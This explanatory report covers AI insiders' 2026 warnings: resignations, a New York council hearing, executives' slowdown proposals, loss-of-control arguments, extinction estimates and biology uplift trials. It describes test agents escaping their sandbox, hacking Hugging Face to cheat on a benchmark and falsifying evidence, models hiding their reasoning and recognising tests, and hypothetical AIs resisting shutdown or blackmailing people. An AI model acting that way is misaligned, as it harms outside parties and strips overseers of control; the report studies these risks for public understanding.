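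Bilal Chughtai, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, followed on September 14. He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that researchers were not on track to solve alignment in time, according to AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). He believed the Hugging Face attack showed that AI could already escape human control and take dangerous actions. He had joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI's risks.

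Only Coxon resigned in September, although the press covered these statements as a wave of departures. Benton had left about two weeks before he posted, which puts his departure in late August, and Chughtai had left in July. Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had published an essay in July about why he left. Coxon cannot have caused these departures, since they came before his own, but he does seem to have affected when Benton and Chughtai talked about theirs. Benton introduced his explanation with "Now feels like a good moment", and Chughtai's "I earnestly believe" repeated a phrase from Coxon's thread.

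### The New York hearing

On October 5, the New York City Council questioned former insiders and company representatives about AI. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part, and that they had ten AI bills before them. Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit papers in 2024, testified remotely under subpoena.

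Coxon told the council that, on the current path, he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", possibly ending in extinction. He blamed a startup mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later, which he said suited a photo-sharing app but not "the most powerful technology ever built". The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he thought a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems, one of the council's ideas, might help in the short term, but that long-term safety required slowing the development of the most advanced models.

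His most specific claim was that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Anthropic's own figures support the first part. The second is more worrying, and outsiders can test it only with the companies' review records, which an investigator could request.

Kokotajlo said that the companies were poor at detecting misaligned AI and getting worse, and that fixes that seemed to work might prove to be "duct tape that will fall off later". As an example, he said that OpenAI had taken days to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face attack. He had left OpenAI two years before the attack, so he did not witness it from inside, but OpenAI's logs could confirm or refute his claim about the delay.

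Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked how to weigh safety against the technology race with China, he replied that China was "not our only potential adversary", because misaligned AI could become another and might one day be more powerful. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Turner also described a dispute at Google over a Pentagon contract. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed the contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

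Meta agreed in late September to appear, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. The representatives who came testified under oath.

Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The other three representatives did not give a number either.

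Dwyer also testified that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that it could keep them under human control. A month earlier, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since Pachocki thought some time remained. But together they raise the question of who would judge whether OpenAI had made its case, and Dwyer's standard means little without an answer.

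The council also asked about Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit from AI. According to Dugan, who covered the hearing for *The Wall Street Journal*, when Dwyer was asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had fired, she said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether it had to do with sharing information.

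The other companies largely talked about regulation. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed "smart regulation" and accepted that states and cities had a role in it. Alice Friend of Google preferred a comprehensive federal framework and said that anything illegal without AI was still illegal with it. This principle covers a person who uses AI to commit fraud, but it is less clear how it would apply to a model that breaks into a company when nobody has asked it to.

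The hearing is one of the effects that can be tied most directly to Coxon. He testified at Menin's request, and she said beforehand that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". That overstated their role, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the summer's attacks themselves. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, noted that the hearing also followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, including at several federal agencies. The council might well have held a hearing on those incidents alone. Without Coxon, it would probably have heard less about extinction, and perhaps less about the rewards for whistleblowers proposed in one of Menin's bills.

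### Public attention

Axios reported that Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X by the day after the resignation. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, even if the same person has already seen it or scrolls past, so the number of people who took in the warning was certainly smaller. The count was still very large for a researcher little known outside the industry.

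Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that Coxon was repeating what others had already said in one form or another. Researchers outside these companies had given similar warnings. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from humans losing control of advanced AI.

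Some circumstances were new in September. Current colleagues backed Coxon within a day, and he was leaving the company with the strongest reputation for caution. People could also connect his warning to recent events, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported cases of an AI system escaping its developers and attacking another company, which had still been hypothetical in 2024.

The news was already full of AI before Coxon posted. In June, according to Stanciuc, the White House had used its national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. Days before the resignation, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Congressional elections were two months away, so politicians in both parties had their own reasons to talk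 about AI. Public concern would probably have grown that autumn even if Coxon had not resigned.

The view counts show that Coxon reached people, but not whether he changed what they believed. Polls could measure that only if they had asked the same question shortly before September 8 and again by September 11, because on the 12th Amodei published a widely reported essay that could also have shifted opinion. No such poll is known.

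### The executives' calls for a slowdown

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on Saturday, September 12, four days after the resignation. In it, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The July letter he had signed called only for the tools to do this later, but he now wanted companies to start slowing down.

He proposed three stages, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out.

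1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside experts permanent access like that of its own employees. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
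3. Global coordination. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Until then, he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown did not let it overtake the United States.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had gone further, raising the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

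Amodei's rivals answered within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details "need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

AFP reported that Coxon had drawn attention to safety and that this prompted the chief executives to make these statements. Amodei gave other reasons, saying that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents hit targets that nobody had told them to attack. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported his worry that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

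Amodei's stated reasons do not settle the matter, because an executive might not admit that a former employee had pressured him into acting. AI companies were already discussing a slowdown before the resignation, which is more persuasive evidence. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. Altman talked about pacing in July, and wrote in September that it had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". On September 6, two days before the resignation, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) described a consensus in the industry and quoted Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace".

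So the executives had largely reached this position before Coxon spoke. He may have affected when Amodei published and how urgently Altman and Musk felt they had to answer, and he almost certainly enlarged their audience. The Business Times said these fears had reached the mainstream "in part" because of his resignation, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Governments and the courts

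President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as hoaxes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's global agreement would need both the US and Chinese governments to join, and neither showed any interest in it that month.

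In late September, Trump signed an agreement that lists voluntary steps for AI companies and, according to KSAT, largely lets them police themselves. Given the timing, the month's publicity may have played some part, but the administration had already set up a voluntary security review for new models in early August, and the September agreement continued that approach. The agreement does little to address Coxon's argument that companies in a race cannot be trusted to restrain themselves, because it relies on their restraint.

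The talk of a joint slowdown also led AI users in Florida and California to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They accused the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to offer customers less. The companies could answer that their executives had expressed the same opinion without agreeing to do anything, but this defence becomes weaker the more seriously they coordinate.

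The suit arose from what the chief executives said on September 12, so it is connected to Coxon only to the extent that he influenced them. But it does affect the remedy he had hoped for, an agreement among American companies on a pace, because the plaintiffs are asking a court to treat such an agreement as unlawful.

### What the companies did

Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their model tests over the summer while they added monitoring and safeguards. They did this in response to the break-ins, weeks before Coxon resigned.

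The most concrete new promise in September, made by both companies, was to admit embedded evaluators. If the companies keep it, people outside their chain of command will be able to see incidents and training methods that only employees see now. That would address Benton's complaint that a company could lose control without the public knowing, as long as the evaluators are free to publish what they find. Amodei presented the idea as his own, and Coxon had not asked for it in the thread.

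OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing. Altman said that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", given "everything happening with safety", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). Nolan had reported on September 9 that the timetable was already slipping towards 2027, though safety may still have been the deciding reason. Anthropic went ahead with its listing that autumn.

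In November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argues in it that developers can change the odds of disaster by training and inspecting their models carefully and, if necessary, holding them back. He therefore objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Coxon would probably agree that the odds can change, but he doubted whether a company would hold back a model when it expected a competitor to release one.

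The companies' plans for stronger models give some reason for that doubt. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best released model. Four days later, in his reply to Amodei, Altman promised to let evaluators in but made no promise to stop the training.

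## What do insiders say could go wrong with superintelligence?

Most insiders who have given public warnings fear that humanity will lose control of a superintelligence. Some also fear that if humans do keep control, a handful of people will gain more power than anyone has ever had. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes loss of control from the danger that people will deliberately use AI to make weapons, including biological ones.

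Few insiders set out the loss-of-control argument in full, but their statements fit together like this:

1. AI companies are racing one another to build superintelligence.
2. AI is taking over the work of AI research, which will speed up progress.
3. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to align or understand them.
4. People could not correct a misaligned system that was far more capable than they were.
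5. Therefore, humanity could permanently lose control of AI, and might not survive.

The conclusion is only that disaster is possible, so nobody has to be certain of the premises to accept it. But the argument depends on all of them. If companies stopped racing, for example, they could wait for alignment research to catch up before building anything more capable.

### The race between companies

Coxon described Anthropic's staff as locked in a race, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes similar pressure in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He stresses that he is not recommending that the field as a whole greatly accelerate.

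Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone falls behind, and the world becomes little safer because its competitors keep going.

However, OpenAI did slow down last summer. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This suggests that the race does not completely prevent a leading company from stopping when it sees a danger.

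But OpenAI's own figures show that restricting one model may change little. In August, the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure systems. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed in the training work that OpenAI analysed.

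### AI doing AI research

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the daily work of AI research. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025.

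Pachocki, among the most senior insiders to predict where this leads, has "a strong expectation" based on internal results that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development".

Hours of agent time are a poor measure of progress, though. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still needs 55% of its original time, so it finishes less than twice as fast. OpenAI expects bottlenecks of this kind to matter more as automation proceeds, and the supply of computing power may matter more too. Its agents also need help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents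 wrote.

That help may become less necessary. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, on both easy and harder tasks, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Insiders have been wrong about the timing before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The evidence for the claim is much stronger in 2026, but the published figures still show people using AI to do research faster, not a system designing its successor unaided.

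### Alignment falling behind

Hubinger stated this premise most bluntly. In a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One*, he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

Pachocki explains that developers create a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, rather than designing it part by part, and that nobody can fully describe the resulting system. Developers then try to align it in two main ways, each with a known weakness.

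- Rewarding good behaviour during training. This can work very well in the average case, but a model may behave differently in situations that its training did not cover. In July, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while they ignored other limits.
- Choosing training data that makes a model's reasoning generally well-meaning. This can give way when developers go on to train the model to achieve very hard objectives, because it may learn to bend its reasoning to justify whatever reaches the goal.

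Since neither method is reliable, developers need to check the results. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work. It tries not to reward or punish that writing in training, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on this check is "progressively diminishing". Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

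Coxon claims that models now routinely recognise tests, which would add to the problem, although recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that its July agents often reasoned about how the test would score them, and this led them to cheat more.

Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment may be keeping up if each new model improves like this, but he thinks much more progress is necessary as models become more capable, and doubts that it will come fast enough. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because a model that has become better at recognising tests could score better without being better aligned.

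OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, but people would have to trust their findings. METR faced this problem when it investigated the July incident, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts. METR's researchers noticed no specific lies in the analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected any, Platformer reported.

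### Whether people could correct it

"They can't even align or control their AIs today," Kokotajlo wrote in September, adding that future systems would be "much smarter and harder to understand", according to CBS News. This premise has the thinnest evidence because nobody has built a system far more capable than people, so insiders have to rely on reasoning. A system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if people switch it off or change the goal. A capable enough system might therefore act to prevent both, even if nobody had trained it to value its own survival.

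It would not need a body to do so. Pachocki expects agents to be able to get into "any but the most secure infrastructure" and to win people's cooperation by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them.

Some researchers think this is a distant problem. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match all human skills, and that people were still better at skills such as multitasking. But Pachocki writes in his essay that AI "does not need to match or exceed all human capabilities" to be very dangerous. It only has to exceed enough of them. For example, a system might be unable to run a school but still be better than any person at breaking into computers.

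Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a different objection in 2023, calling it "utterly impossible" that AI would develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people will have time to notice and correct it.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, thought disaster was more likely to come gradually than from an AI that appeared "out of the blue". He feared that people would deploy AI everywhere until society could no longer function without it. By then, switching it off might mean switching off hospitals and power grids too. LeCun's objection is therefore much weaker against slow dependence than against a sudden takeover.

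### From loss of control to extinction

GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger did not spell out how AI might wipe people out. Insiders can reasonably answer that they do not need to know the exact method. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison helps explain why people might be unable to stop a superintelligence. But a chess program is designed only to win, so the comparison does not explain why a superintelligence would do anything that killed people.

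The usual explanation is indifference. A powerful system with a slightly wrong goal could kill people as a side effect. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) describes "genie behavior", in which AI models carry out requests in ways that people do not expect or want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and this included his food and his daughter. In a thread that Townhall reproduces in *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026), Coxon expects systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

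Losing control of superintelligence would not necessarily lead to extinction. Humanity might survive for a long time, perhaps comfortably, alongside systems it could not correct. This is why Coxon, who thinks loss of control is more likely than not, told New York's councillors only that it "could end in human extinction".

### The Hugging Face incident

The event that insiders cite most often as evidence for these fears happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly one it had never released. The test environment was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face without any person directing them to.

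The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. In many cases, an agent had found the right answer days earlier but carried on because it had wrongly concluded that the scoring would also check how it got the answer. Continuing the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

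80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. Others refused to join in, and when one agent proposed emailing a real person, another firmly objected.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents' attack on Hugging Face. One of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided to let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20.

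Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant a takeover in which AI first takes over the company that built it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes her in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) to explain why the incident worries him. He also quotes a description of agents falsifying evidence.

The law professor Kate Klonick draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), where she argues that the models "escaped because someone left the door open". OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and she thinks the company's account turned its own failure into an advertisement for its models' power. She wants independent audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders, none of which requires believing that AI is about to go rogue.

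OpenAI's later findings support her point about the safeguards. Its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning was not running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also found that a model's tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

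Klonick's explanation does not really contradict the insiders. She describes AI companies as ordinary firms that cut corners, and Coxon resigned partly because he expected a race to make them do that. The fact that the agents had an opening also does not explain why they used it. Anthropic changed how it explained its own incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies during tests, which were left connected to the internet because of a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner. At first, Anthropic mainly blamed its operations. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that after finding a fourth case in September, the company put more emphasis on the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning.

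The July incident is good evidence that current alignment methods can fail badly, and that a leading company may not notice for weeks. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could correct a superintelligence. These agents got in one another's way and misjudged how the test would score them. Hugging Face locked them out, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the agents were trying to harm people or take over the company.

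### If the companies keep control

Solving alignment would remove one danger but could worsen another, the concentration of power. Kokotajlo wrote on the day Coxon resigned that if the companies succeed, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", with superintelligences that obey "a tiny handful of people".

A dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist. AI systems that reliably obeyed their owner could do the same work without refusing or leaking. They would also leave fewer employees who could blow the whistle. Pachocki shares this concern and expects that "a few people operating a large computer" will be able to carry out projects that once took thousands of experts.

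Competition might keep any one company or country from dominating the rest, if several have similar systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. But recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a long one, and Pachocki notes that advances in algorithms tend to go with access to computing power, which only a few companies have in large amounts.

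Governments could also overrule a company, as the White House did in June when it forced two of Anthropic's models offline. That might protect the public from the company's executives, but it would move their power to officials without spreading it more widely.

The remedies for the two fears, concentrated power and loss of control, can conflict. Lau and colleagues report that in July more than 20 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration not to restrict models that anyone can download, arguing that this would consolidate power among a few developers. Releasing a model to everyone spreads power, but nobody can then recall it if it turns out to be dangerous, which is what people worried about loss of control most want to avoid.

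### Comparing the extinction estimates

Researchers often call a person's estimate of AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes published figures of 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher". The best-known estimates from insiders concern different events and periods, so they don't answer the same question.

| Insider | Date | Estimate | Event | Period |
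|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 10–20% | AI takes over and many or most humans die | None given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Jacob Coxon | October 2026 | More likely than not | Humanity loses control of AI | None given; assumes "the current path" |

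Christiano and Kokotajlo were estimating the chances of different events, and Kokotajlo's figure includes catastrophes that most people would survive. His higher figure therefore does not show that insiders became more frightened between 2023 and 2024. In the interview where he gave his figure, Christiano also said that the chance of "doom" might reach 50-50 shortly after AI matched human abilities.

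Reports can also obscure who made an estimate. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight*, a machine-written summary, attributes one man's estimate of up to 70% to current and former OpenAI staff as a group, so a reader could easily mistake it for a consensus.

One person could hold both Coxon's estimate and Hubinger's, although Coxon's sounds far more pessimistic. Someone who puts the chance of losing control within ten years at 55%, and thinks one in five of those cases would end in extinction, would estimate the chance of extinction at 0.55 × 0.2, or 11%. Hubinger said only that his figure was above 10%, so he may believe 11% or something much higher.

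Modest disagreements about the argument's four premises can produce very different overall probabilities. If someone gives each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 13%. At 90% each, it is about 66%.

Hubinger's is the only estimate in the table with a definite period, so it is the only one that converts into a yearly risk. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10%, the chance of survival is 90%. At a constant yearly risk *r*, humanity has to survive ten years in a row:

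(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years works out to about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it. At the same yearly rate, the risk over thirty years would be about 27%, so a person who gave that figure for 2056 would not necessarily be more worried than Hubinger.

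A constant rate probably does not suit this risk, which is likely to change more from year to year than the risk of an asteroid strike. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", and said he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*. His 10% could mean a risk of 0.1% a year for five years, then about 2% a year for the next five. If nearly all of the danger fell in the two years after a superintelligence appeared, the risk would be about 5% in each of those years.

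The total also depends on whether superintelligence arrives. If it has an even chance of arriving within the decade and accounts for nearly all of the risk, a 10% estimate of extinction in that time implies about a 20% chance in the case where it arrives. Averaging the risk over ten years makes it look steady and small, but most of it would depend on whether developers had solved alignment before they built the system.

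## Why do insiders name biological weapons as the nearest danger?

Biological weapons could become a danger sooner than a superintelligence that escapes human control, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. A person who already wants to kill large numbers of people might need only a chatbot that knows more biology than they do. The chatbot would not need goals of its own or power over anything. Some germs also spread from person to person, so a small group could do far more harm with such a germ than with a bomb.

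Warnings about biological weapons make two different claims, that a person could misuse a model to make such a weapon and that an AI system outside human control could use one itself. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against misuse, but not against a system pursuing its own aims, because there would be no request to refuse. Anthropic assesses weapons misuse and misaligned AI as separate threats in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that it publishes with new models.

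Insiders who mention biological weapons usually mean that people could misuse AI to develop them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave this warning earlier than most. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Fewer insiders describe an AI using such a weapon itself. Kokotajlo's forecasting group did so in a scenario published in 2025, in which one ending has a misaligned AI killing most people with biological weapons.

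### What Saunders, Kim and Coxon warned about

William Saunders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024, seven months after he left OpenAI and a few days after the company announced its o1 model. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, called o1 the first system "to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He did not say that it could help novices or lead to new weapons. He had left before o1 came out, so he probably relied on what OpenAI had published about it.

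His inside knowledge was about how OpenAI worked. He said the company had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and he saw a real risk that it would miss such capabilities in later models. He also said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This matters for biology because a company's filters run on its own computers, so a thief with a copy of the model could use it without them.

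Devin Kim, an engineer suing xAI, says his warnings about Grok extended to weapons of mass destruction, a category that covers nuclear and chemical weapons as well as biological ones. He alleges, according to Financial Express, that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, indicated he "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one". These are claims in a lawsuit, and the article mentions no test in which Grok helped anyone make a weapon.

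In September 2026, Jacob Coxon told the broadcaster Andrew Marr that if AI caused a disaster in the next three years, he would expect a biological weapon or a new virus, not a robot takeover, according to LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*. LBC does not report whether he expected a person or an AI to be responsible. Coxon had worked on pretraining, not biological safety, and he cited no test or incident, so his remark is better evidence of what people at these companies worry about than of how likely such an attack is.

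### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. A model that recites a textbook provides almost no uplift, since the person could have read the textbook.

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people with similar skills and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Ideally, the graders do not know which participants had access to the models. Because the assignment is random, the models probably caused any large difference between the groups' results.

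*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

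Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Dividing one success rate by the other gives a risk ratio:

0.052 / 0.066 ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The observed ratio was below 1, so the AI group did slightly worse, but with only nine successes in total, chance could easily have produced the gap. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

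The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. It also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

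AI helped novices much more with work they could do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. They had the 10 alternate between working with and without models, and assigned each of the 47 to one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

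Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

The two trials are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured what novices could work out at a desk, while Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do at a laboratory bench. The models of mid-2025 seem to have helped novices far more with the desk work.

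### What a capability threshold triggers

Developers run tests like these before releasing a model and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
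- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*.

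A month later, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its own high-risk level for biology, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was also concerned about "novice uplift". Notebookcheck reported that in September 2026 the company still rated GPT-6 Astra as High for biological and chemical risk, below its top level, Critical.

When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 abilities, it uses software to check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and it limits who can get an exemption. It also pays people who find ways around the safeguards, watches for misuse and guards the model against theft.

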